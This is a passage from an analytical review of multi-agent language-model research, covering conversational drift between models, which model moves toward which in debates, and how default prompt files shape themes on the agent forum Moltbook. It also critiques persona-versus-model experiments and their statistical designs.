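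### Alike in one answer, distinct after twenty turns

These differences may seem to conflict with *Artificial Hivemind*, where models from different developers gave similar answers to the same request. Subtracting the topic average explains much of the contrast. Suppose that eight models answer a question, that each embedding has length 1, and that every pair of answers has a similarity of 0.8. Their average then has a squared length of (1 + 7 × 0.8)/8 = 0.825. After one subtracts it from each answer, the remainders have a squared length of 1 − 0.825 = 0.175, and the dot product of any two is 0.8 − 0.825 = −0.025. The similarity is now

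−0.025 / 0.175 ≈ −0.14

Subtracting the topic average removed what the eight texts had in common, which was most of each embedding. This included any shared style as well as the shared subject. If every model wrote about the death penalty in the same cautious tone, that tone would be part of the average and would not show up in the clusters. So clusters in topic-centred data show that models differ in consistent ways, but the differences may be small compared with what the models share.

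That cannot be the whole explanation, because Ko and Geiping subtracted the same topic average from early and late responses. Even by this measure, the models were close together at the start and became more distinct as they talked. Tests that stop after one answer would miss this increasing difference.

### Who moves toward whom

A forum also brings different models into contact. For each topic, let s_A and s_B be the end points of models A and B in self-play, and m_A and m_B their end points when they debate each other. Ko and Geiping define pair contraction as

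C = 1 − |m_A − m_B| / |s_A − s_B|

A value of 100% would mean that the two models' last responses have identical embeddings, and 0% would mean that they are as far apart as in self-play. The average over 17 pairings was 23.6%. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano came much closer together (68.0%), while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended slightly further apart (−1.3%). Some contraction is expected even if neither model's habits change, because m_A and m_B come from the same conversation and probably concern the same argument, whereas s_A and s_B come from separate conversations.

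Contraction does not show which model moved. For that, Ko and Geiping calculated the partnerward pull, the share of the way that a model travels from its own self-play ending toward its partner's:

α_A = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

The dominance of A over B is α_B − α_A, which is positive if B moves more toward A's habits than A moves toward B's.

Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano the highest, 0.67. Haiku also dominated all five of its partners, with dominance ranging from 0.54 over Nemotron to a negligible 0.04 over Qwen. In the reported pairings, nano debated only GPT-4o mini, so it never faced Haiku.

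When nano was paired with GPT-4o mini, nano moved 0.67 of the way toward GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini's dominance was 0.36, so it must have moved roughly 0.30 of the way toward nano. Together they covered about 0.97 of the distance between their self-play endings, so contraction would have been about 97% if both had moved only along the line between those endings. It was 68%, so much of the remaining distance lies in other directions. This sideways movement was large for every model, between 0.73 and 0.89 of the distance between the self-play endings, which means a mixed conversation is not simply a compromise between two models' habits.

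aryaj's pairing of Claude Sonnet with Grok gives an idea of what else can happen. The two invented a colour called "synchroil", wrote a covenant to honour it and performed a rite. Sonnet then warned that they were repeating a pattern, and the conversation faded into a few symbols.

Partnerward pull is a less reliable measure than contraction because a model's ending would vary if the debate were run again. If A's self-play ending happens to be unusually far from B's, A's next ending will probably be closer to B's even if B has no influence, and the formula counts this as pull. The bias is greater for models whose endings vary more. If models that vary more across topics also vary more across reruns, the bias would make nano look easier to influence than GPT-4o mini, because nano's endings were much more spread out. It would also make Haiku's dominance over GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash look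 smaller than it is, because Haiku's endings varied more than theirs. The evidence for Haiku's dominance is therefore stronger than the evidence that nano is easily influenced.

The trait scores support this. Models commented on the conversation more when debating Haiku than in self-play, and no other partner increased this as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 had the strongest effect on flattery.

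Ko and Geiping also tracked opinions by asking each agent to rate statements about the topic from 1 to 5 after every turn. In mixed-play, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents tended to move toward the neutral middle, and some GPT agents that had started as opponents became more supportive. Grok stayed strongly supportive. The responses of supporters and opponents among the Grok agents also grew similar in their embeddings, while their stances stayed apart. Agents on one forum could therefore come to write alike and still disagree, and comparing embeddings would not reveal a faction based on that disagreement.

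### Why the conversations drift

One explanation is that a conversation amplifies small biases. Each copy receives a message with a slight tendency, say toward warmth, and replies with a little more of it. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), Scott Alexander argues that a bias too faint to notice in one output can grow out of control when a model keeps building on its own output. For illustration, if each message strengthened a tendency by 5%, it would be almost 19 times as strong after 60 messages. Unlike the averaging in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, amplification can move identical copies together, far from where they started.

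This account fits the gradual stages of bliss and explains why one model's copies usually end up in similar places. It also predicts weaker drift when something outside the conversation keeps interrupting it, as a task did in Anthropic's audits. It doesn't explain why one tendency wins over another. That explanation has to come from training, as the changes between Claude generations and between Olmo's checkpoints also suggest. How a conversation opens may matter too. *Mapping LLM attractor states* (Bricknell, 2026) describes attractors as stable patterns that resist disturbance up to a point. Ko and Geiping report that this work found several clusters in DeepSeek-V3 that could be predicted from the conversation the model started with. A model may therefore have more than one attractor.

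Another explanation is that models may slip out of the assistant character that developers train into them. That character is made for talking to a person who wants help, and little may keep it in place when the other speaker is a copy of the model. Ko and Geiping cite a study in which Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to the assistant character. Models drifted along this direction in long conversations, particularly those about the models themselves or with vulnerable users. aryaj suggests a more drastic change, in which the model goes back to behaving like the base model, which continues text without playing an assistant.

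Drift away from the assistant persona fits Claude's spiritual language better than it fits the behavior of GPT-5.2, whose copies kept drafting plans and offering to tailor them. That looks more like exaggerated assistant habits. Olmo's early loops also consisted of stock assistant phrases, which a return to the base model doesn't obviously explain. Amplification can explain both kinds of ending, since the amplified habit can be an assistant's or one that training had kept in the background. None of these studies tested the explanations against one another. Researchers could test them directly by weakening one tendency inside a model and checking whether its conversations then settle differently.

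### From two speakers to a forum

All of these conversations have two speakers who take strict turns and normally see everything said so far. On Moltbook or Chirper, an agent reads a feed, meets many others and can stay silent, and much of what it has read is not included in its next model call. Having the option to leave was enough to keep most of Claude Opus 4's conversations from reaching the bliss state. Typical Moltbook accounts may also be active too briefly to drift this far.

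aryaj tried a small simulation of a forum, with Moltbook's main prompts and a sample of its data. After turn 20, the Claude agents were writing about consciousness, a popular subject on the real site. Since the agents had real Moltbook material to work from, it may have suggested the subject to them. The test shows that a forum format does not prevent this kind of drift, but it gives no idea of how often drift occurs in ordinary threads.

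The effect of persona prompts is almost as uncertain. Ko and Geiping prompted agents to take a side on tuition fees, and the differences between models persisted. But those prompts gave only a line or two of instruction. A character description of the length common on Chirper is much stronger, and might keep copies of one model distinct from each other for a whole conversation. The mix of models also matters. If agents mostly reply to others on the same model, each model could develop a recognisable manner. In a mixed thread, the other agents might adopt the manner of one model, such as Haiku.

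## Common themes on Moltbook and the default instructions behind them

Agents on Moltbook often write about what they are, how they remember things and what they do for their owners. Most of them run on OpenClaw, which gives the model much the same text before every post. This could explain the shared themes more simply than the tendency of Claude's long conversations to drift toward the topic of consciousness, though that tendency could also explain some of them.

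### How much of the writing is about the agents themselves

Estimates of the share of messages about identity in Moltbook's first weeks range from about a fifth to two thirds, mostly because researchers counted different things. The highest comes from *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026), which covers 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments from 27 to 31 January. After removing exact duplicates, Holtz found that 68.1% of messages contained at least one identity word, 37.6% a word about human relations and 31.2% a word about memory. One message can count under several themes, and the word lists are broad. "Think", "feel" and "being" count as identity, and "state" and "log" count as memory, so "I think the server returned the wrong state" would count under both. Individual terms were much less common, with "memory" in about 10% of all messages, "my human" in 9% and "consciousness"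 in 6%.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, assigned each post to a single theme. They used an algorithm to sort the titles of 106,136 English posts, written up to 4 February, into 150 clusters, then grouped the clusters by hand into six themes. The largest was consciousness and identity, with 30.9% of posts, followed by code and infrastructure (22.0%), tokens and markets (18.0%), greetings and community rituals (15.7%), security (8.0%) and help for humans (5.4%). Memory was not a separate theme, so a post about waking up with no memories went under identity, while one about a task system that survives a full context window went under code. Help for humans is also much narrower than Holtz's human relations theme, which would include any post that mentions an owner.

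*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest estimate of how much agents post about themselves and covers the longest period, with 361,605 posts from 27 January to 18 February. The paper used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify 733 topics as being about AI agents themselves, relations between AI and humans, human society, or something else. Topics about agents themselves made up 21.3% of the posts. A separate classification by subject put 28.0% of posts in science and technology, 22.8% in economy and finance, and 10.3% in philosophy and opinion.

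The 21.3% figure deserves little confidence. Claude classified each topic from only a label and ten keywords, and every post in the topic received that classification. When three human reviewers read individual posts, their majority judgment matched the topic's classification in just 35.3% of cases. The reviewers often disagreed with one another too, so part of the mismatch comes from overlapping categories. For example, a post in which an agent describes repairing its own memory files is about both the agent and software.

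The three figures, 68%, 31% and 21%, therefore do not show that agents lost interest in themselves during February, but they all show that self-description is common. The two studies that sorted posts by subject also found many technical posts and many about money.

### From the default text to the themes

To see what a model receives before it writes, Dube and colleagues inspected the configuration of one agent, called Corvus. OpenClaw first supplies a general system prompt of about 9,600 tokens and tool descriptions of about 8,000. The model then receives configuration files (3,430 tokens), a record of the agent's Moltbook activity (3,750) and instructions from Moltbook (500). Together these come to about 25,300 tokens. A typical post that the agent might reply to is 200 tokens long, which adds less than 1%.

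One of the configuration files, the persona prompt SOUL.md, contains the phrases "Have opinions" and "You're becoming someone" and the sentence "Each session you wake up fresh; these files are your memory." A scheduled task called the heartbeat starts the agent every 30 minutes to four hours. The software downloads the current instructions from Moltbook, which direct the agent to read the feed, "upvote generously" and "leave thoughtful comments". The instructions rank engaging with other agents' posts above writing new ones.

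Even if the underlying model had no particular interest in its own nature, it would still have to write something for a forum of agents, and its default instructions talk about becoming someone and waking up without memories. That text gives it a subject and a reason to have a view on it. Some posts follow the text closely. In one post collected by Li and colleagues, the writer describes waking every morning with no memories and checking a diary to find out who they are. A joke post reproduced by Dube and colleagues lists the stages of being a new agent, the first of which is reading 14 files and discovering that "apparently I have a soul and it's in a .md file".

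Agents write technical posts about failed logins, scheduled jobs and better ways to store notes. These could come from other parts of the model's input, such as tool descriptions, schedules and the results of earlier actions. A file called USER.md, presumably about the owner, would give every agent a human to mention. The instruction to welcome newcomers warmly fits the tone of the greetings. Li and colleagues classified 44% of posts in the greetings theme as happy, compared with 16% of all posts.

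The instruction to comment may also explain why so many comments have little substance. Dube and colleagues classified 62.3% of comments as "low-substantive", a category that includes stock praise and advertising. That figure is too high because it includes 408,466 comments to which they assigned no topic. Their software had classified exactly that many comments as not being in English, and a comment in Chinese can still have substance. Among the English comments alone, the share is 56%.

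The default text can account for several large themes on Moltbook, but finance is harder to trace to it. None of the instructions that Dube and colleagues quote mention trading or tokens, yet about a fifth of posts were about finance in both studies that sorted them by subject. Owners with something to sell are a more likely source. One of the most frequently copied messages in Holtz's data advertised a cryptocurrency named after the American president and appeared 2,050 times.

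### Testing the link

Dube and colleagues argue that the structure of the context window largely determines what agents write about, which they call Architecture-Constrained Communication. Their case for SOUL.md's influence relies on its position, since models tend to give more weight to text at the beginning of a prompt than in the middle. But in the order they describe, the system prompt and tool descriptions come first. About 17,600 tokens precede the configuration files, which places SOUL.md roughly two thirds of the way through. By their own reasoning, this should weaken its effect.

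SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md, a second file that gives the agent a name and a character, are also short, at 710 tokens together, or under 3% of the fixed text. If topics depended only on the amount of text, agents would write mainly about their tools. The content of the two files probably matters more than their position or length. A sentence about waking up without memories gives a model much more to reflect on than a list of software functions does.

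They also argue that self-reference is strongest where the context contains the most material about identity. They cite the finding that 24.7% of science and technology posts are about agents themselves, compared with 5.2% of economy and finance posts. However, SOUL.md is included in every call, whatever the agent writes about, and they did not measure what else was in the context of agents that wrote about finance. The highest shares are in community and social posts (46.6%) and philosophy posts (44.2%). A philosophy discussion would probably contain more about the self than a trading discussion even without SOUL.md.

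The main weakness is that Dube and colleagues had no comparison group of agents with a different SOUL.md or none. They inspected one agent, on a version of OpenClaw released on 4 February, eight days after the first posts in their data. They propose shortening SOUL.md or rotating its content to see whether agents write less about themselves, but they have not run this experiment. For now, the link between the file and the themes is a plausible reading of the text with a few striking examples.

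The underlying models may also contribute. Exchanges on Moltbook are mostly too short for the slow drift seen in 30-turn conversations, but a model could still favour consciousness as a subject from the first post. The default text and the model would then both make posts about consciousness more likely, and theme shares cannot separate their effects. Human steering could also explain the theme, since an owner can ask for a post about consciousness. Dube and colleagues cite an analysis, *The Moltbook Illusion*, that found signs of human influence in 54.8% of agents.

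In one post in their collection, an agent reports that it ran on Claude Opus 4.5 an hour earlier and now runs on Kimi K2.5, a model from another developer, after someone replaced its access key. The account stayed on the site and went on to discuss identity, drawing on the Stoics. This fits the idea that files can carry a theme from one model to the next, but it is weak evidence because the swap itself was a good reason to write about identity.

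In the averaging model, a shared SOUL.md would bring the agents' starting positions closer together before any contact, much as a shared underlying model does. Unlike the effect of the underlying model, the effect of the file should weaken as owners replace the default text with their own.

### Why different forums can look alike

Shared instructions might also make Moltbook's forums hard to tell apart. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five forums that exist under the same names on Moltbook and Reddit: consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and offmychest. It used 73,899 posts and comments from Moltbook and 189,838 from Reddit, all from 27 January to 9 February. A simple classifier that guessed which of the five forums a text came from, based on its words, was right 60.3% of the time on Moltbook and 74.1% on Reddit.

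They also listed the 200 most distinctive words of each forum and, for each pair of lists, divided the number of shared words by the number of words that appear in either list. The result averaged 0.340 on Moltbook and 0.221 on Reddit, which corresponds to roughly 101 and 72 shared words out of 200.

Much of this sameness may come from agents that post in several forums. On Moltbook, 33.8% of agents posted in at least two of the five forums, compared with 0.5% of Reddit users. Such an agent brings its persona prompt, favourite phrases and perhaps its advertisements to each forum. When Goyal and colleagues included only authors who posted in a single forum, the classifier's accuracy rose to 80.2% on Moltbook and barely changed on Reddit, at 73.5%. Vocabulary overlap on Moltbook fell to 0.194, or about 65 shared words. The researchers conclude that the sameness between forums comes mostly from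 shared authorship rather than from anything inherent in AI-generated language.

The classifier result is less convincing than it looks. Once every author belongs to one forum, recognising the author is enough to identify the forum. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the five forums had no differences in subject at all, and that the classifier recognised the author of a text 75% of the time and otherwise guessed. It would be right in

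0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.80

of cases, which is about the accuracy that Goyal and colleagues found. They don't report keeping each author's texts entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, which would prevent this shortcut.

Moltbook's agents are recognisable enough for this shortcut to matter. In a separate test with 50 of the most active authors, a classifier identified the writer of a text 89.6% of the time on Moltbook and 45.8% of the time on Reddit. Recognition must be much harder among the 3,338 single-forum agents, many of which posted only a few times, so the shortcut probably explains only part of the rise. It would also have little effect on Reddit, where nearly all authors already kept to one forum and limiting the sample to those authors changed almost nothing.

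The fall in vocabulary overlap is better evidence because it involves no training or testing, but the single-forum agents may be unusual. An owner who builds a bot to discuss share prices will send it only to the trading forum, and its vocabulary will be distinctive because of its purpose. Goyal and colleagues did not assign agents to forums, and they call the result correlational. Shared authorship very likely makes the forums look more alike, but it is uncertain how much of the difference from Reddit this explains.

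Their authorship test also bears on monoculture. The 50 active agents were easier to tell apart than 50 people, the opposite of what we would expect if a common model and common instructions made all agents write alike. Using only eight features of style, such as sentence length and the rate of questions, the classifier still correctly attributed 48.6% of Moltbook texts and 14.7% of Reddit texts, against 2% for guessing. At least the busiest agents, then, can share a subject and still have recognisable styles. The typical agent is less distinctive, since most Moltbook authors in the wider sample write in similar styles and only a minority differ greatly from the rest.

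### Few accounts speak for agents as a group

An agent can wonder what it is without joining a group. To form a group, agents must also think of themselves as "we". In the five matched forums, that word appeared about twice as often in Moltbook posts as in Reddit posts, but it can also mean an agent and its owner, or people in general.

Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, set a stricter standard. A strong identity claim must refer to AI agents as a group (A). It must also do at least two of three things: describe circumstances that agents share (B), set agents apart from others (C), or state what agents are owed, threatened by or obliged to do (D). With each letter equal to 1 if the post meets the condition and 0 if it does not, a post qualifies when

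A = 1 and B + C + D ≥ 2

A post about waking up with no memories would normally fail at A, although it would count as identity in the theme studies.

Cha and Kim used a Qwen model to code 1,362 posts by 227 authors from 19 April to 3 May 2026. More than three quarters of the posts were about outside events, such as court rulings, security breaches and new benchmark results. Only 78 posts, by 26 authors, made a strong claim. Two authors wrote 44% of these and five wrote 62%. In a comparison sample of 300 posts not chosen for their connection to events, nine made a strong claim and about 13 referred to AI agents as a group.

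Only 26 authors made the 78 claims, but about 66 would have made at least one if each claim had come from a randomly chosen member of the 227 authors. Some of this concentration reflects how unequally the accounts post, since the most active tenth of all authors on the site wrote 78.1% of its posts in those two weeks. The coding is also uncertain, because Claude Sonnet, as a second coder, confirmed only 19 of the 50 strong claims it rechecked. If Claude's stricter reading is right, such claims are even rarer, and the shares of the leading authors could change.

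The term "frame entrepreneurs" in the title comes from research on social movements, where it describes the few people who do the most to present an event as the concern of a whole group. Cha and Kim use it as an analogy, and acknowledge that a handful of busy accounts whose prompts favour such language would produce the same data. There is also little sign that these accounts have a following. Posts on outside events attracted more comments than other posts, but strong identity claims did not increase the number.

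Even the accounts that make these claims rarely seem to divide agents from one another. The outsiders in their posts are most often AI companies, regulators or humans in general. A post that sets agents against regulators groups all agents together, whatever their model or persona. Such posts might help unite agents, but they are not evidence of factions among them.

### Crustafarianism, the lobster religion

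Crustafarianism, also called the Church of Molt, looks more like a group within the population. Its lobster imagery probably comes partly from input the agents share. The names "Moltbook" and "OpenClaw" both suggest a crustacean, and agents have them in their context when they write. An agent can therefore put a playful lobster reference in a greeting without learning it from another agent, although popular posts in the feed can spread the imagery further.

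Li and colleagues found newcomers who described their arrival as hatching or molting, added a lobster emoji and referred to a "Crustacean Code". They interpret these signs as passwords that show an agent belongs, and write that agents police the norms against outsiders. They give no count of posts with lobster signs. Their evidence supports a shared custom, but the exclusion of outsiders is conjecture because they did not test whether agents respond differently to newcomers who leave the signs out.

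The church barely appears in these studies. Among the examples that Dube and colleagues print, it comes up in a comment on a post by an agent called KingMolt, who ordered readers to kneel or resist. The comment, which they describe as a recruitment script, seems to call the Church of Molt a "GRIFT" and tells readers to follow another account. Hostility toward a rival is closer to factional behaviour than using an emoji is. Still, one operator with a prepared message could produce it, and other replies to the same post were stock congratulations and advertising.

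The believers would be a faction only if they kept treating one another differently from non-believers. A researcher could test this by posting pairs of greetings that differ only in the lobster signs and recording which agents answer and how. Votes would be a poor measure even if the site showed who cast them. Li and colleagues counted about 305 upvotes for every downvote, as one would expect from agents instructed to upvote generously.

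To remain a member, an agent would also need a record of its membership in SOUL.md or a memory file. Without one, any mention of lobsters in its next greeting would have to come from the feed or from the names of the site and the software.

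## Underlying model against persona prompt in a live experiment

Researchers cannot use Moltbook's archive to separate the influence of the underlying model from that of the persona prompt, so they need agents whose settings they know. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) used OpenClaw to run thirteen such agents on the live site. Each agent ran for about 400 sessions in one week and posted into the same feed as everyone else.

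The control agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenClaw's default files. Four others had a different SOUL.md, four had a different underlying model, and four had extra rules in AGENTS.md, which contains an OpenClaw agent's operating instructions. All thirteen had the same checklist for every session: answer replies to their own posts, read the 25 newest posts on the site, comment on three that interest them, upvote, and post something if inspired.

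Wilson and colleagues then measured the agents' posts and comments. They calculated a question rate by dividing the number of question marks by the number of sentences, and a contradiction rate by doing the same with phrases such as "I disagree", "however" and "but".

| Agent | Difference from the control | Words per utterance | Question rate | Contradiction rate | Submolts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
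| Control | none | 91.9 | 7.8% | 10.8% | 8 |
| Oracle | persona | 9.3 | 0.0% | 3.2% | 5 |
| Explainer | persona | 261.5 | 6.2% | 10.6% | 9 |
| Contrarian | persona | 122.1 | 23.4% | 32.7% | 7 |
| Mirror | persona | 84.3 | 4.8% | 7.7% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | model | 215.9 | 2.1% | 16.3% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | model | 190.9 | 1.6% | 20.2% | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 | model | 95.6 | 0.0% | 15.4% | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | model | 144.5 | 2.6% | 13.6% | 6 |
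| Maverick | high autonomy, memory kept | 89.0 | 18.6% | 6.3% | 8 |
| Sentinel | low autonomy, memory kept | 84.5 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 4 |
| Drifter | high autonomy, memory wiped | 66.2 | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5 |
| Ghost | low autonomy, memory wiped | 93.2 | 5.3% | 7.0% | 11 |

### Does the persona matter more than the model?

In their abstract, Wilson and colleagues call personality the dominant influence on behaviour, mainly because of the huge spread in length. They later write that no single layer dominates on every measure, which fits the table better.

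The spread in length depends heavily on the choice of personas. The instructions in Oracle's file are to prefer one precise sentence to a paragraph and to ask no questions. Those in Explainer's file are to give complete answers and to use headers or numbered steps in long ones. Any model that follows instructions will write much less as Oracle than as Explainer, so the 28-fold gap between them mostly reflects how different their instructions are. Without Oracle, the longest average in the persona group, including the control, is 3.1 times the shortest. The corresponding ratio for the models is 2.3, even though nothing in their files told some of them to write more than others. GPT 5.4 asked as few questions as Oracle did, although nothing in its files forbade them.

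The control differed from the four model agents in its instructions as well as its underlying model. At the start of each session, the control and the persona agents were told to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", while the model agents were told only to engage with the platform. All four model agents contradicted others more often than the control did and asked fewer questions, but either the model or the wording could be responsible. The model agents can fairly be compared with one another because they shared the same instruction, and their average lengths still differ by a factor of 2.3.

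The model was not quite the only difference, even among these four. OpenClaw kept up to 200,000 tokens of past activity for the Claude agents before summarising it, but only about 130,000 for GPT and Qwen. Moltbook also makes agents solve a disguised arithmetic problem before a post becomes visible. A model that is bad at these problems would have fewer visible posts, but the paper gives no failure rates by model.

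The number of submolts an agent joined ranged from 1 to 8 across models and from 4 to 9 across personas, counting the control in both. This contradicts Wilson and colleagues' claim that model choice had surprisingly little effect on that number. They also attribute the control's broad participation to its default instructions rather than its model, but the Sonnet agent had the same default files and stayed in one submolt all week. Unless the difference in session instructions explains this, the underlying model is the more likely cause.

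Each condition had only one agent, so any of these differences could also be due to chance. Four hundred sessions give a precise average for that agent, but they are not independent tests, because OpenClaw carries the agent's history from one session to the next. For example, if Sonnet's first comments happened to attract replies in the General submolt, it would keep returning there to answer them, following its checklist. A second Sonnet agent might have started in another submolt and stayed there.

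The agents could also influence one another. The paper reproduces a conversation between the Sonnet and GPT agents about how a memory changes each time it is used. Both agents had account names that suggested which models they ran on. They were the only two agents that never left General, and their replies to each other may have helped keep them there.

### Wiping the memory files

The experiment tests interaction history only in the four agents with extra rules. Maverick and Drifter could act on their own judgment, while Sentinel and Ghost first had to check whether a contribution was necessary, accurate and safe. Maverick and Sentinel kept their memory files, but the researchers wiped Drifter's and Ghost's files each session and told them to treat every session as a fresh start.

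Among the cautious agents, Ghost, which had no memory, appeared in 11 submolts, while the agent with memory appeared in 4. Among the free agents, Drifter, which had no memory, appeared in 5, while Maverick, which had memory, appeared in 8. Wilson and colleagues suggest that Ghost explored widely because an agent without memory does not become attached to particular communities, but this would also predict that Drifter explored more than Maverick. Memory may have opposite effects on cautious and free agents, but with only one agent of each type, the pattern could be due to chance.

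Chance or a difference in activity is quite a plausible explanation for Ghost's behavior. Its rules warned against joining new submolts without careful consideration, yet it appeared in more of them than any other agent. An agent that publishes more has more opportunities to appear in new submolts, and the paper does not report how many utterances each agent produced. Ghost's rules also called for short responses, but its responses were slightly longer on average than the control's.

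The wipe may not have removed much history either. OpenClaw maintained a running session for each agent, so earlier activity could still reach the model without a memory file. Moltbook also returned notifications and replies to the agent's posts. Drifter and Ghost may therefore have lost their notes but kept some of their history, which would make history look less important than it is.

### A design that would separate the causes

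A better experiment would run every model with every persona, put several agents in each combination, and either keep or wipe everything an agent could know about its past. All agents would receive the same session instruction and neutral account names. For agent r with model i, persona j and memory setting k, a measurement such as words per utterance could then be written as

y_ijkr = μ + M_i + P_j + H_k + (MP)_ij + e_ijkr

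Here μ is the overall average, and M, P and H are the effects of model, persona and memory. The term MP is the interaction, the extent to which a persona changes one model more than another. The last term, e, is whatever is peculiar to the individual agent, including luck. (A full analysis would add the interactions with memory.)

Wilson and colleagues never ran Oracle on Claude or Contrarian on GPT, so they could not estimate the interaction between model and persona. They recommend testing such combinations in future work. An invented example with two models and two personas shows why the interaction matters. The numbers are average words per utterance.

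| | Talkative persona | Terse persona |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 160 | 80 |
| Model B | 100 | 60 |

Suppose the control is model A with the terse persona, and the researchers change one thing at a time. Changing the persona adds 80 words and changing the model removes 20, so the persona looks four times as important. If the control is model B with the talkative persona, changing the persona removes 40 words and changing the model adds 60. Now the model looks more important, although the agents are the same. Across all four combinations, the personas differ by an average of 60 words and the models by 40.

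We can also calculate how much of the total variation each factor explains. Persona moves the average 30 words above or below the overall mean of 100, which gives a variance of 30², or 900. The model effect is 20 words, and the interaction is 10. Suppose memory moves the average by 5 words in either direction, and agents with identical settings have a standard deviation of 20. The last column repeats the calculation with personas half as far apart.

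| Source of variation | Variance | Share | Share with milder personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 900 | 49% | 21% |
| Model | 400 | 22% | 37% |
| Interaction of model and persona | 100 | 5% | 2% |
| Memory | 25 | 1% | 2% |
| Individual agent | 400 | 22% | 37% |

With milder personas, the model explains more of the variation than the persona does, even though the models are the same. A finding that persona explains half of the variation therefore applies only to the set of personas tested. An experiment meant to describe Moltbook would have to draw its personas from Moltbook.

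The last row is the reason each combination needs several agents. Luck alone gives the difference between two single agents a standard deviation of √(400 + 400), or about 28 words, which could easily hide the true 40-word difference between the models. With five agents in each of the eight combinations of model, persona and memory, each model has 20 agents, and the standard deviation of the difference between the models' averages falls to 20 × √(2/20), or 6.3 words. That is small enough to detect the model effect, but not to detect the 10-word difference from memory reliably. An 80% chance of detecting the memory effect at the usual 5% significance level would require about 16 agents per combination, or 128 in all.

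To study factions, researchers would also have to record whom each agent replies to and randomly assign whose posts it sees, to avoid mistaking selection for influence.

### What crossed experiments have found

Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) crossed models with personas in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, although they used a simulated forum and did not wipe memory. They built each persona from a real Moltbook account's name, biography and up to five old posts. Across 214 simulations with 20 to 40 agents each, they rotated the personas among five fairly small open models from different developers. The main outcome was the number of comments an agent's posts received.

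In simulations with two models, the underlying model explained 10.2% of the variation in comments per post, and the persona explained 8.6%. With four models, the shares were 31.7% and 5.6%. The underlying model can therefore matter far more than a realistic persona. When Roytburg and Ippolito tested predictions on data they had not used for fitting, each factor explained about 7% of the variation in the two-model simulations. With four models, the underlying model still explained 32%, while predictions from the persona were worse than guessing the average.

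The rise from two models to four partly reflects which models took part. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b attracted far more comments than the other models, and it was in 94 of the 190 simulations with two or three models and all 24 with four. It wrote long posts, and its lead in comments in the four-model simulations fell by about half, from 0.90 to 0.46 standard deviations, once the researchers accounted for post length.

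Roytburg and Ippolito also trained classifiers to recognise the model or the persona behind a single post or comment. The classifiers picked the correct model from five options 92% of the time and the correct persona from 43 options 33% of the time, compared with 20% and 2.3% for random guessing. With all of an agent's posts combined, accuracy was 80% for the model and 73% for the persona. When the classifiers used a text representation designed to capture only style, accuracy was 76% for the model but 22% for the persona. This suggests that the model shows mainly in style and the persona mainly in subject matter, as when copies of GPT-5.2 could talk about climbing but kept their habit of building frameworks.

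*Stable Personas* (2026) reports almost the opposite shares. Persona explained 92.3% of the variation in models' descriptions of themselves and 89.5% of the variation in observers' ratings, while model choice explained 0.3% and 2.6%. The large share for persona is unsurprising, like the difference in length between Oracle and Explainer, because the scores measured how strongly a persona came across and the comparison included models with no persona at all. Neither result shows how much a typical persona would affect an agent's choice of whom to answer.

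Self-descriptions are also a poor guide to choices. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that a model's questionnaire answers reliably revealed which personality it had been assigned, while its behaviour in tasks mostly did not. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) changed the story around a task while keeping its structure, and found that the story explained 5 to 31 times as much variation in agents' actions as the persona did. The persona's effects carried over between stories mainly when its description referred to an available action, such as a preference for conversation when the agent could talk. Oracle's ban on questions is that kind of instruction, but many owners may describe only a character.

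Removing SOUL.md altogether may also change less than expected. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) reports a test in which five Claude Code agents spent 30 hours in a simulated island world without the file and with a shortened system prompt. Their range of activities did not clearly differ from that of agents with the file. A test with five agents could easily miss a moderate effect, and agents with a similar range of activities could still talk about them very differently.

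### Giving agents different values

People often form factions around values, so several researchers have assigned values to agents directly. *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, which include power, security, benevolence and self-direction. The theory arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides.

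Huang and colleagues used stories to give agents values. They matched 84 ethical dilemmas to the ten values and had a language model write stories in which someone's response to a dilemma reflected a value. A second model discarded implausible stories. Each agent then reflected on its stories and drew from them a statement of what it valued, which became part of its persona. Some agents had one assigned value, others had two neighbouring ones, and a control group had none.

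In groups of 4, 10 or 30, the agents spent 25 rounds inviting one another to private conversations. According to Huang and colleagues, agents without assigned values formed loose clusters with no clear theme. Agents with one value formed tight groups around shared values, with few ties between groups. Agents with two values also formed groups, but with more ties between them. This would be a case of personas dividing agents that all ran on the same model.

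The evidence for the division is thin. The paper describes the clustering as strong but reports no measure of it, and it illustrates each condition with a single network. One of its examples is a cluster of hedonism and conservation. Conservation covers security, conformity and tradition, which are not next to hedonism on the circle, so it is hard to see what value the cluster's members shared. Huang and colleagues also do not report whether agents treated members of other clusters worse, so the clusters do not yet count as factions.

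After the conversations, each agent proposed two rules for its community. Huang and colleagues sorted the rules into three types named after political philosophers: Rousseau for consensus and inclusion, Locke for individual rights and fair procedure, and Hobbes for hierarchy and order. Nearly 90% of the rules from agents without assigned values were of the Rousseau type. Among agents with assigned values, 80.3% of the rules were of the Rousseau type and 15.7% of the Locke type. Assigned values made the proposals somewhat more varied, but most still had the consensual tone that agents on this model adopted without them. If each percentage came from the 60 rules proposed by one group of 30 agents, the difference would be only about six rules.

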